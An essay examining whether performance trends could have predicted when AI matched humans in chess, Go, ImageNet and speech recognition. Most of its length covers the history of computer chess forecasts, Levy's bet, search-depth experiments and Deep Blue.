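# Could performance trends have dated AI's arrival at human level? Chess, ImageNet, Go and speech recognition

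## How a performance trend is turned into a date

Trend extrapolation forecasts when a measurement will reach a given level by assuming that it will keep changing at the same rate as in the past. In artificial intelligence that level is often human performance, and the crossing date is when the best machine first reaches it. The records of four crossings can be used to test the method. In chess, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, software made fewer errors than a trained person in 2015. In the board game Go, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a professional in 2015 and the top-ranked player in 2017. In the transcription of telephone conversations, Microsoft researchers reported parity with professional transcribers in 2016, a result that was still disputed in 2017. The test is how far ahead, and how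 accurately, someone with the earlier measurements could have predicted the year of each crossing.

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, call trend extrapolation the most widely used statistical forecasting technique. They think most past attempts to forecast AI went badly, with a 1995 chess extrapolation as the exception. They suggest the chess forecast did better because chess had an accepted measure of human performance, while most of the failed forecasts concerned machine intelligence in general, which has no such measure.

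### The four measures

Chess players have the Elo rating, which the physics professor Arpad Elo devised to turn results into a number. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The Elo formula gives a player rated 200 points above an opponent an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. The World Chess Federation uses a table instead (FIDE, 2023), which also gives 76% for 200 points. For 400 points, the formula gives 91% and the table 92%. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* puts a master at 2200, an international master at 2400 and a grandmaster at 2500. Kasparov, the first player to pass 2800, peaked at 2851.

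Machine ratings were always less reliable than these, because machines seldom met people under tournament conditions. Regan counts only a few hundred such games over 40 years, and a dozen at most for any major version of a program. The United States federation calls a rating provisional if it rests on 25 games or fewer. A program that scores 50% in 25 games without draws could be up to about 145 points stronger or weaker than its opponents (a 95% range). Draws narrow the range somewhat. Chess programmers also tracked search depth, counted in plies (one ply is one move by one player).

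A Go player who has just learned the rules ranks at about 30 kyu, and the number falls to 1 kyu as the player improves. The next grades are amateur 1 dan up to 7 dan, followed by professional 1 dan up to 9 dan. Among amateurs, one grade is worth roughly one handicap stone, a free move at the start of the game. Players earn professional grades only through national qualifying systems, according to Irish Go's *Ranking System*, so a professional grade for a program can only be an estimate or an honour.

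The European Go Database assigns 2000 points to the rank of 1 kyu, 2100 to 1 dan, and 100 more for each further amateur grade. Professional grades are only 30 points apart, from 2700 to 2940. A program at 2700 that gains 100 points a year would therefore reach the top professional grade in 2.4 years, while a forecaster who expected one grade a year would allow eight. Go points also aren't equivalent to chess ratings. A 1 kyu player should score about 71% against a 2 kyu player, who is rated 100 points lower, but the same gap in chess gives an expected score of 64%.

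The standard measure for images is top-5 error. In the annual ImageNet contest, each photograph has one correct label out of 1,000, as the organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. A system offers five labels for each photograph and errs only if none of them matches. An error of 6.7% on the test set of 100,000 photographs therefore means about 6,700 misses. Systems get five guesses because a photograph might show a strawberry and an apple while its label mentions only the strawberry, and a system with one guess could not know which fruit the label named.

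Speech researchers use the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose a speaker says these ten words, "please send the final report to the office by noon", and the software writes "please send a final report to office by about noon". The transcript has one wrong word ("a" for "the"), one missing word (the second "the") and one added word ("about"), so the WER is 3/10, or 30%. Because added words count as errors, the WER can exceed 100%.

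### The rule, and how its errors grow

With a measure in hand, the forecast takes one line:

crossing date = today + (threshold − present level) / yearly gain

The threshold is the performance level that counts as human. In an invented example, the best chess program is rated 2400 and the threshold is 2800. If the best programs have been gaining 50 points a year and continue at that rate, the 400-point gap will close in eight years.

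An error rate needs a different version, because it cannot fall below zero. A system can go from 20% error to 15%, but no system can take five points off an error of 4%. The usual assumption is that the error falls by a constant percentage each year, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If that yearly fall is r, then

years to crossing = ln(present error / threshold) / −ln(1 − r)

Suppose the best program mislabeled 20% of images last year and mislabels 15% now, while people mislabel 5%. If the program's error keeps falling by a quarter each year, as the constant-percentage rule assumes, it will reach the human level in 3.8 years. A straight line through the same two measurements falls five percentage points a year and reaches that level in two years.

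Progress in a field can appear to slow or hold steady depending on whether a forecaster plots raw accuracy or error on a logarithmic scale. The blog post *performance trends in ai* (2017) described progress in image recognition as slowing down. A later correction to the post points out that raw accuracy has to flatten as it nears 100%, and that on a logarithmic scale ImageNet error improved along a roughly straight line from 2010 to 2016, with a jump in 2012. This was easy to see in 2017, but a forecaster at the end of 2011 had the results of only two contests, too few to tell which curve progress was following.

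Even with the right curve, small errors in the inputs shift the predicted date by years. The table compares a steep trend with a shallow one for the hypothetical chess program, which is still 400 points short.

| | Gain of 50 points a year | Gain of 20 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast as it stands | 8 years | 20 years |
| True gain is 10 points a year lower | 10 years | 40 years |
| True gain is 10 points a year higher | 6.7 years | 13.3 years |
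| True threshold is 100 points higher | 10 years | 25 years |

An error in the threshold shifts the forecast date by the size of the error divided by the yearly gain, so halving the slope doubles the shift. For the same gap between the present level and the threshold, halving the slope roughly quadruples the shift caused by a small error in the slope itself. Overestimating the slope also shifts the date more than underestimating it by the same amount. If the shallow trend overstates progress by 10 points a year, the forecast is 20 years too early, but if it understates progress by as much, the forecast is less than seven years too late. Uncertainty about the present level has the same effect as uncertainty about the threshold, so the 145 points of noise in a 25-game rating amount to about three years on the steep trend and more than seven on the shallow one.

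The human threshold is hard to set, even though people can be tested directly, because their scores vary. Russakovsky and colleagues tested two annotators who had practised on the ImageNet categories. The one who trained on 500 images had an error of 5.1%, and the one who trained on 100 had an error of 12.0%. If machine error falls by a quarter each year, it will reach 12.0% about three years before it reaches 5.1%, whatever its present level.

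The date for speech recognition also depends on which human error rate is used. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, sent the test recordings through Microsoft's ordinary transcription service and found a human error rate of 5.9%, against 5.8% for their software. Researchers had long cited 4% for people, which Xiong and colleagues could trace only to a "personal communication". On another part of the test, calls between friends and family, the professional transcribers got 11.3% of words wrong. Getting from 5.9% to 4% takes 1.4 years if error falls by a quarter a year, and 3.7 years if it falls by a tenth. The software's lead of 0.1 percentage points is small compared with the difference between these baselines.

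This method assumes that the trend continues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies that assumption as the method's main limit, because the method cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. A breakthrough appears as a discontinuity, a jump that analysts measure in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the invented program gains 150 points at once when 50 a year was normal, that is a three-year discontinuity, and the crossing comes about three years early. A plateau delays the crossing, and Regan finds that gains in chess ratings do flatten over the long run. Forecasters still use the method. The research organisations Epoch AI and METR extrapolate trends in computing power and in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and the same review recommends comparing several independent trends, with more confidence where they agree.

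### What counts as human level

In chess, the events that people describe as reaching human level lie almost half a century apart. Machines entered the human range, playing about as well as a beginner, by 1957, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts. That date is rough because it rests on a chart whose sources the group could not find. Deep Blue won its celebrated match against Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts points out that six games are too few to establish that it was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts dates lasting superiority over the best human players to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 on the Swedish computer chess list, above any rating a person had then achieved. This date is also uncertain because, as Regan notes, games between computers do not connect to the human rating system.

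In Go the last two events nearly coincide. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates beginner level to before 1987 and superiority to 2017. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May of that year, and a version announced in October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have won more than half. This inference assumes, as Elo ratings do, that differences in strength add up across opponents, but 11% is a very low threshold for a program that had just beaten him in a match.

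Image classification has no human champions, so AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses two other human levels. Software passed the median accuracy of five untrained people, 81%, in 2012, and passed the better of two trained annotators in 2015. The untrained people were acquaintances with no time limit, which makes them a weak sample, though the best of them scored 89%, slightly above the less practised annotator's 88%. In speech recognition, human level has meant matching paid transcribers on a particular set of recordings, a much lower standard than lasting superiority over the most careful listeners.

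*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that when AI crosses an expert baseline, it does so quickly and permanently, partly because the human baseline stays fixed. Chess supports the claim about permanence but not the one about speed, since nine years separated the match and the rating. The human record also rose slightly, from Kasparov's 2851 to Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014, and AI Impacts suspects that top players improved by learning from the machines. Still, the choice of event affects the date far more than this 31-point rise. A forecast of 2000 for chess would have been three years late for the match and six years early for the rating.

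### When a crossing counts as foreseeable

The same test can apply to all four cases. AI's arrival at human level was foreseeable if a rule chosen beforehand predicted the date, within a stated margin of error, from the data available at the time.

A rule for turning a performance trend into a date must specify the measure, the first year of data, the shape of the curve, the threshold and the event that counts as crossing it. Someone who already knows the date can usually find a combination of these choices that reproduces it. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known, makes that combination look like the natural one.

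Two kinds of forecast meet the condition on data. A contemporaneous forecast was published before the outcome, and if it passes the test, at least one person foresaw the crossing. An analyst calculates a hindcast after the outcome, using only data from an earlier date. A hindcast can show only that someone could have foreseen the crossing, and it deserves less weight because the analyst chose the rule after the event. A hindcast that uses the simplest available rule is more convincing than one that uses a carefully fitted curve.

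The stated margin of error has to be narrow enough that the forecast could turn out wrong. The lead time should be stated with it, because missing by two years is a better result from ten years out than from three. For the invented chess trends, a forecaster who allowed for an error of 10 points a year either way in the slope would have to say "in seven to ten years" for the steep trend and "in 13 to 40 years" for the shallow one. Both forecasts might come true, but only the first would have been precise enough to help anyone plan.

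## First predictions and rating curves in computer chess, 1957 to 1985

The best-known early forecast for computer chess came before any program had a rating. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, told the Operations Research Society of America that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon had prepared the address with Allen Newell, and they published it in a journal as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The paper also predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs.

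Simon and Newell based their predictions on a few working programs and the pace of research, as the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show. One program could prove theorems, another had learned to tell two printed characters apart, a third played a fair game of checkers, and several covered "the rudiments of chess". Simon admitted that successful examples were still very few. The argument rested on the programs' use of heuristics, which are rules of thumb for problems that no practical procedure solves systematically. Simon and Newell expected this approach to spread to everything people think about.

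They had no series of measurements to extrapolate. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman et al., 1990) dates the first programs that could follow the rules of chess to 1958. Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) later put machines at about 800 points in 1956 and the world champion at about 2700. On those figures, the forecast required machines to gain 190 points a year. The best program of 1967 was rated about 1500, so the actual gain was about a third of the required rate. Deep Blue's victory came 30 years later than forecast.

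The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* mockingly offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (Simon and Newell, 1958) answered his charges that the forecasts were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Simon still defended the predictions in a 1998 email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess*. He called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons, although the dates make that description hard to defend, at least for chess.

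### Levy's bet

In August 1968, nine months after Simon's ten years ran out, the Stanford AI professor John McCarthy lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that none would, and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet, according to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982).

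Levy recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) that he was earning £895 a year at the time. Nobody wrote the terms down. Levy would collect if no program had beaten him by the end of August 1978. Seymour Papert, another AI researcher, joined for £250 about a year later and said he would have accepted five years instead of ten. Ed Kozdrowicki, a chess programmer, also put in £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his share, which brought the total to £1,250. He also made a side bet that the winning program would be one he had helped to develop.

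Levy based his bet on his knowledge of chess and on his easy win over a program by Alan Kotok a few weeks before the party. McCarthy relied on his confidence in AI research and expected an intelligent program to win. After losing the bet, he wrote to Levy that he didn't mind, because the progress had come from "brute force" programs, which examine enormous numbers of positions with little understanding of them. Neither man seems to have used a rating or a rate of improvement.

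By 1973 Levy was even more confident. In a passage that PaperBackSwap quotes, he wrote that he would win even if the bet ran for another ten years, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, citing the lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades. He would have won the extended bet, since no program beat him in a match until Deep Thought did in December 1989, but he was wrong about the world champion. He was right that the ideas were not advancing much, but faster computers could make programs stronger without new ideas.

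The deciding match took place in Toronto in August 1978. Levy played Chess 4.7, a Northwestern University program running on a Cyber 176 mainframe, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. He drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the fifth. He won the match 3½ to 1½, and the players did not play the sixth game. (*Chess and Informatics* gives 4½ to 1½, which would have taken six games.) Levy made quiet moves whose purpose lay too far ahead for the program to calculate, but it "just killed" him in the fourth game, when he experimented with sharp tactical play.

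Levy's score of 3½ out of 5 corresponds to a rating difference of 147 points. He thought that without the experiment he would have won by 3½ to ½, which corresponds to 338 points. The match settled the bet, but it was a very poor measure of how far behind the program was, because a single game could more than double the estimate.

### From 1500 to 2200

Better measurements came from programs that entered human tournaments often enough to earn a rating. The first was MacHack, written by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It began with one draw and four losses in 1966, for a rating of 1243, according to a timeline in Hyatt's forum post *Re* (2001). ChessBase gives its official rating, tentatively, as 1523 and its best performance in one tournament as 1820. The average tournament player was rated around 1500, so MacHack had reached about that level by 1967.

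Programs gained almost no strength between 1968 and 1973, according to *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner 1974). No program had held a stable rating above MacHack's class. TECH, a simpler program, was rated about 1300 when Rushton and Marsland (1973) surveyed the field. Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, took the lack of progress as a sign that the standard design was near its limit, and built a program that used more chess knowledge and less search.

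The plateau ended within a few years. By 1976 the Northwestern program was rated about 1800, a level Frey (1983) describes in *Second Appendix CHESS 4.5 and CHESS 4.6* as clearly inconsistent with talk of an early machine champion. Hsu and colleagues report that the program passed 2000 in 1979 and that Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories, passed the master level of 2200 in 1983.

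Performance ratings from single tournaments were far above these official ratings. Hyatt's timeline lists a performance rating of 2271 for the Northwestern program over six games in Minnesota in 1977, six years before Belle's official rating reached 2200. It also lists 2530 for Carnegie Mellon University's Hitech machine in 1985. A forecaster who plotted the best performances would have put the programs years further along than one who plotted official ratings.

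### Why faster computers played better chess

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. It lists its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It then scores the final positions, mostly by counting the pieces each side has left, and works backwards from those scores, assuming that each side always chooses its best move. This procedure is called minimax search.

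A typical position offers about 38 moves, so every extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning cuts that multiplier to about six. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the material level, and then finds that a second move lets the opponent win a knight. It can drop the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because none of them can make that move better than the first.

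One more ply therefore takes about six times the speed, and doubling the speed adds about 0.4 of a ply. Hitech examined 120,000 positions a second, or 21.6 million in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move. At a factor of six per ply, a nine-ply search examines about 10 million positions and a ten-ply search about 60 million, so on this simple count Hitech could search nine plies per move.

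By the 1970s programmers had noticed that ratings rose almost in a straight line with search depth. Hsu and colleagues put the gain at about 200 points per ply, and in 1990 they extended this trend to project a rating of 3400 for their next machine. The idea that deeper search could make up for a lack of chess knowledge was unpopular among AI researchers. In a history of computer chess, published in the book that Thompson (1990) prefaced, Tony Marsland called Belle's convincing play-off win at the 1980 computer world championship perhaps the best evidence for the idea up to then.

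James Gillogly, the programmer of TECH, had found a way to separate hardware's contribution from software's. *The technology chess program* describes TECH as deliberately simple. It searched every line to the chosen depth and judged the final positions by material alone. Gillogly offered it as a benchmark that would improve as computers did. In 1978 he plotted playing strength against machine power and called the result the "technology curve". According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the horizontal axis is the binary logarithm of positions searched per second, so each unit is a doubling of speed. If a program plays better than the curve predicts for its speed, the difference must come from something other than hardware.

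Monroe Newborn, who organised the annual computer tournaments, independently made a similar plot in the same year. He plotted the tournament results of different programs against the number of positions they searched in three minutes, and suggested that doubling the speed added about 100 points. If each extra ply requires searching six times as many positions, that is about 260 points per ply. Using real tournament results was an advantage, but the faster programs may also have been better written, in which case some of the gain he attributed to speed came from better programming.

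Neither plot had dates on it, so a forecaster who wanted a year also had to predict how quickly computers would speed up. Levy and Newborn later compared the best tournament performances directly with the years in which programs achieved them. In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) calls the extrapolations from all these comparisons speculative.

### Programs against themselves

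Ken Thompson, one of Belle's designers, found a cleaner test. He played Belle against a copy that searched one ply less but was otherwise identical, so any difference in results had to come from depth or luck. In an experiment published in 1982, he ran five matches of 20 games each, from four plies against three up to eight against seven. The deeper version gained an average of 246 Elo points per ply. In a second experiment, published in 1983, Joe Condon and Thompson had versions searching four to nine plies each play 20 games against every other version. The average gain over those 300 games was 217 points per ply.

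Thompson recalled in 2005 that his rough calculations in the early 1980s had suggested world-class play would require searching 12 or 13 plies deep. Belle searched about eight at the time. Searching four or five plies deeper would require a machine 1,300 to 7,800 times faster, or 10 to 13 doublings in speed. If speed doubled every two years, a machine would reach that depth between about 2004 and 2009. If it doubled every 18 months, the range would be about 1998 to 2002. Even if Thompson was right about the depth, the choice between these two doubling times shifts the date by at least five years.

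Other programmers repeated the self-play test over the next 14 years. Two of the teams varied thinking time or speed instead of depth.

| Year | Program | Search depths | Average gain in Elo points | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | TechMate | not fixed | 156 per doubling of time | 32 to 1,367 |
| 1990 | Hitech | 4 to 9 plies | 195 per ply | 16 |
| 1990 | Lotech (Hitech with less chess knowledge) | 4 to 9 plies | 232 per ply | 16 |
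| 1994 | Zugzwang | not fixed | 109 per doubling of speed | 50 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 3 to 9 plies | 228 per ply | 20 |
| 1997 | The Turk | 3 to 9 plies | about 200 per ply | 80 |

The shape of the curve mattered as much for forecasting as its average slope, because a straight line would predict the champion's defeat too early if each extra ply added less strength than the one before. In Condon and Thompson's results, the gains seemed to shrink from six plies onwards, while in those from The Turk they seemed to grow. Szabo and Szabo (1988), who ran the TechMate games, combined their results with Belle's and concluded that the advantage of better technology falls rapidly as machines become more powerful.

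Before running a much larger experiment, Heinz reanalysed the whole series and found that none of it could establish whether returns diminished. Most of the matches had only 16 to 80 games. TechMate played more games in some matches, but too few at the long thinking times where a decline would show. Heinz estimated that a test for diminishing returns needs at least 1,000 games per match.

The standard error of a score w over n games is √(w(1 − w)/n), if a draw counts as half a win and half a loss. A version that scores 75% is an estimated 191 points stronger. The 95% range around that estimate is 42 to 477 points after 20 games, 111 to 295 after 80, and 167 to 217 after 1,000. A fall from 240 points per ply to 180 could not have been detected in any of Thompson's matches.

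Heinz goes further and says that the old experiments give no confident measure of the differences in strength. That seems too harsh for the averages. Pooling the five matches of Thompson's first experiment narrows the range to roughly 160 to 330 points per ply, and several other programs gave averages near 200. In 1985 Newborn also recorded how often a deeper search changed Belle's choice of move in 447 positions from real games, and the results followed the self-play data closely. There was good evidence that depth helped a great deal, but nobody could tell from it whether the gain would hold for another five plies, or whether a gain against a near-identical copy would carry over in full to games against people.

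### What the ratings implied by 1983

A forecaster could have estimated a rough date from the official ratings alone, by drawing a straight line from MacHack's 1523 in 1967 through the latest rating and extending it to the highest rating any human had then reached. That was Bobby Fischer's peak of 2785 on the international scale. The programs had American ratings, and Levy put the American scale about 150 points higher, so the equivalent threshold for them was about 2935.

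| Data up to | Gain per year | Crossing date, threshold 2785 | Crossing date, threshold 2935 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | none | never | never |
| 1979 | 40 points | 1999 | 2003 |
| 1983 | 42 points | 1997 | 2000 |

The forecast of 1997 is right partly by luck, because it ignores the difference between the two rating scales and depends on starting the line in 1967. A line from the Northwestern program's rating of 1800 in 1976 to Belle's 2200 in 1983 rises by 57 points a year and gives 1993 or 1996. The 1983 data therefore reasonably support a forecast of between 1993 and 2000. That range is useful ten or more years ahead, and it includes the Deep Blue match, though not the lasting superiority that AI Impacts dates to 2006. The same method gave no date when applied to the data available ten years earlier.

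Experts drew different conclusions from this record. Levy won a second bet, a five-year wager of $1,000, by beating the reigning computer champion Cray Blitz in 1984. He then stopped betting because Belle's results looked to him like the start of serious progress. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player.

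## Forecasts of a computer world chess champion, 1986 to 1996

Official ratings up to 1983 supported a date between 1993 and 2000 for a computer to match the best human player. Over the next decade, programmers, players and writers published their own forecasts, ranging from 1992 to never, although most of them were looking at the same few machines.

### Levy's curve and the Edmonton poll

Two years after his last bet, David Levy considered when programs would beat the world champion in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986). That year he also extrapolated the programs' performance ratings from 1967 to 1985, which projected that they would reach world champion level in 1994. Phelps and Whitley (1993), in the Usenet chess group discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, give this figure from Levy and Monroe Newborn's *How Computers Play Chess* (1991). Levy and Newborn's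 book aimed to offer expert insight into when computers would beat the best humans, according to Albillo (1997), in *How computers play chess*.

Performance ratings from single tournaments were well above official ratings, so Levy's method was bound to give an early date. A line from MacHack's best tournament performance rating, 1820 in about 1967, to Hitech's 2530 in 1985 rises 39 points a year. It reaches Bobby Fischer's record of 2785 in 1991 or 1992, and the American equivalent of that record, about 2935, in 1995. Levy's forecast of 1994 falls between those dates.

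The 1991 book also listed the answers of 43 computer scientists and strong players who attended the world computer championship in Edmonton in May 1989. They were asked when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. Leaving out anyone who answered "never", the mean was 2005, and Whitley put the median at about 2000. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the designer of the winning machine, Deep Thought, said 1994. The chess master Larry Kaufman said 1995, and Robert Hyatt, the main author of Cray Blitz, said 2000. Levy said 2014, twenty years later than his own curve implied, and David Cahlander said never.

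The median is the better summary because a few distant dates can shift the mean a lot. Changing one of the 43 answers from 2000 to 2100 would raise the mean by more than two years without changing the median. The respondents were also about as well informed as anyone could be. The event drew 24 teams from nine countries, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, and Deep Thought won all five of its games there.

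Readers of the Usenet group pointed out in 1993 that "defeat" in the question could mean winning one game or winning a match. Hyatt, who had answered the poll, remembered it as a match for the title. Some readers expected a match win to come much later than a game win. Don Wedding gave 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match, and Roy Eassa gave 1993 and 2003. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996 and a match against him in May 1997.

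### The projection of 3400

At a press conference in Paris in January 1988, someone asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied, and he offered to advise any grandmaster who was having difficulties with computers. Ten months later Deep Thought, a computer built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament. By the summer of 1990 Deep Thought had scored 50% in 10 games against grandmasters and 86% in 14 games against international masters, as Hsu and colleagues reported that October in *Scientific American*. Its American rating was 2552.

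Three members of the team had by then joined IBM, where they were designing a successor to examine a billion positions a second. They projected its rating from its speed, in four steps:

1. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second, so the new machine would be about 1,333 times faster. (The article also gives a round figure of 1,000.)
2. Each extra ply costs a factor of six, so the gain in depth is ln 1,333 / ln 6, or 4.0 plies. With the round figure it is 3.9.
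3. At 200 points per ply, the gain Ken Thompson had found with Belle, four plies are worth 800 points. With the round figure the gain is about 770.
4. Deep Thought's performance rating since August 1988 was a little over 2600, and 800 points more makes 3400.

Hsu and colleagues wrote that a rating of 3400 was about 500 points above Kasparov's record, which implies a record of about 2900, presumably on the American scale. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 500 points higher is expected to score 95%, or nearly 23 points in a 24-game match. Yet the team expected speed alone to produce only "a serious challenge" to the champion. They thought that with a long list of other improvements the machine would win, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

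Pierre Nolot, who commented on the article for the French magazine *Pour la science*, noticed the mismatch. Alliot (1990) translated his remarks for Usenet in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*. Nolot calculated that a machine rated 3400 would lose only about one point in 25 games against Kasparov, and asked why the team did not write that it would destroy him. Nolot didn't believe it would. In his view, Deep Thought had no grasp of strategy, and Kasparov had more to fear from the young grandmasters Ivanchuk and Gelfand.

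Hsu replied within two days that the 3400 figure came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the English text made the team's reservations clear. His reply resolves the contradiction but weakens the forecast. If the team really expected a close match, it was subtracting several hundred points from its own calculation, and the article gave no rule for how many to subtract.

Alliot disagreed with Nolot about the outcome. He doubted that chess was only tactics, but he thought a machine could beat the champion by tactics alone within a few years. Even world championship games contain tactical mistakes, he argued, and a fast enough computer would exploit every one.

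### Berliner's objection and a smaller gain per doubling

Hans Berliner, who built Hitech, reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. He and three colleagues had played versions of Hitech against each other at different search depths. Regan quotes them as finding that earlier projections had repeatedly overestimated the real gain. They argued that small increases in depth cannot make up for an existing gap in chess knowledge, and that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce world championship chess "in any foreseeable time".

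Berliner's programs had gained about as much per ply as Belle, so his measurements were not the source of the disagreement. Murray Campbell co-wrote both papers, which conflict less than they seem to. Berliner and his colleagues wrote about small increases in depth with no new knowledge, while the Deep Thought team planned to search four plies deeper and improve the program's chess knowledge.

A third estimate assumed an even faster machine but gave it a much lower rating. In *Speculation*, a passage of the book *Parallel Computing Works*, Robinson (1995) considers how strong a chess computer engineers could build within five years of 1990. Chips would become about 30 times faster over that period if their speed doubled every year, and running 1,000 processors together might make the machine another 250 times faster. Robinson assumes that each doubling of speed above a rating of 2500 adds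 only 40 points.

| | Hsu and colleagues | Robinson |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought's speed, positions a second | 750,000 | 500,000 |
| Planned speed, positions a second | 1 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Doublings of speed | 10.4 | 12.9 |
| Gain per doubling | 77 points | 40 points |
| Gain per ply | 200 points | 103 points |
| Total gain | about 800 points | about 515 points |
| Projected rating | 3400 | near 3000 |

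Both rules go back to Thompson's experiments with Belle. Hsu and colleagues used the average gain, while Robinson used 40 points on the assumption that the gain shrinks as programs get stronger. Belle's later results had suggested such a decline, but nobody had played enough games to establish it. Assuming a constant gain instead of a declining one therefore added about 400 points to the forecast, even though the lower forecast was for a machine almost four times as fast.

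Either forecast would have put a computer at or above Kasparov's level. Robinson cautioned, however, that the machine's style would be very unbalanced and that the best humans might still thwart it with deep positional play. Robinson also noted that leading computer scientists had already lost a series of bets with Levy through overconfidence.

### Why the machine was late

The plan to search a billion positions a second was public by November 1989. Chess for All Ages (2015) reproduces a report from Harvard, where an IBM representative announced the plan during a visit by Kasparov. Kasparov had just beaten an experimental version of Deep Thought 2–0 in New York, and said he would find a way to deal with computers when they were strong enough to worry him.

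To reach a billion positions a second by 1992, the team had to double Deep Thought's speed more than ten times in about two years, or once every ten weeks. No trend in computing supported that pace. The forecast depended on a plan to build new chips, each several times faster, and run a thousand of them together.

Only three people were working on IBM's chess machine. Chabris's *The Last Human Champion?* (July 1996) describes how the schedule slipped. Thomas Anantharaman left late in 1990, and his replacement, Joe Hoane, arrived the following year. Hsu spent several years designing the chip alone and finished it in July 1995, but a serious bug then forced a second version. IBM nearly cancelled the project more than once. In the meantime, the team used an interim machine for its games, Deep Thought II, which had up to 24 chips and examined 3 to 5 million positions a second.

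When Deep Blue met Kasparov in February 1996, it had about 200 chips and examined about 100 million positions a second, a tenth of the planned one billion. It was 133 times as fast as Deep Thought had been in 1988, which means speed had doubled roughly every 13 months. At that rate, the machine would have reached a billion around 1999. Chabris reports that expert predictions before the match ranged from a 4–2 win for the machine to a 6–0 win for Kasparov. Deep Blue won the first game but lost the match 4–2.

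Three weeks later Horgan (1996), in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, asked the team about its forecast. C.-J. Tan, the manager, said the project had taken longer than expected. Campbell denied that the team had ever predicted a particular rating, and said many readers had misread a carefully qualified graph. Tan said the goal for the match was a rating of about 2800, far below 3400.

Delay was only part of the explanation. At 100 million positions a second, the rule of 200 points per ply still gives a rating of about 3150, 250 points above the 2900 the team had implied for Kasparov. A player with that advantage should score 4.8 points out of six, but Deep Blue scored two. If there were no draws, a score that low would occur less than 2% of the time. The rule of 40 points per doubling gives a rating of about 2880 and an expected score of 2.8, much closer to the result.

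Six games are a small sample, and Deep Blue's moves suggest a stronger player than its score does. Regan later rated the moves at 2915, plus or minus 200 points. Kasparov was rated 2800 on the international scale, so this puts Deep Blue anywhere from 85 points below him to 315 above, a range that includes both rules' predictions. On balance, the evidence of 1996 favoured the smaller gain per doubling but did not rule out the larger one.

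### Forecasts without a curve

John McCarthy had lost a ten-year bet to Levy in 1978. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, McCarthy (1989) thought it plausible that by 1999 known techniques and faster hardware would produce a program able to beat the champion under normal match conditions, probably using special chess hardware. In 1968 he had counted on intelligent programs. He now based his forecast on the crude methods that had succeeded instead, though he still regretted them.

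Other forecasters were bolder and gave fewer reasons. COMPUTE!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) reported a prediction by Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery that a computer would be world champion within four years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) that a computer would defeat the champion by 1998, according to AGIRecord's *Ray Kurzweil*. A deadline like this is easier to meet than an exact date, because an earlier win also counts. AGIRecord also lists forecasts he made alongside this one that failed, including that dictation would replace keyboards during the 1990s.

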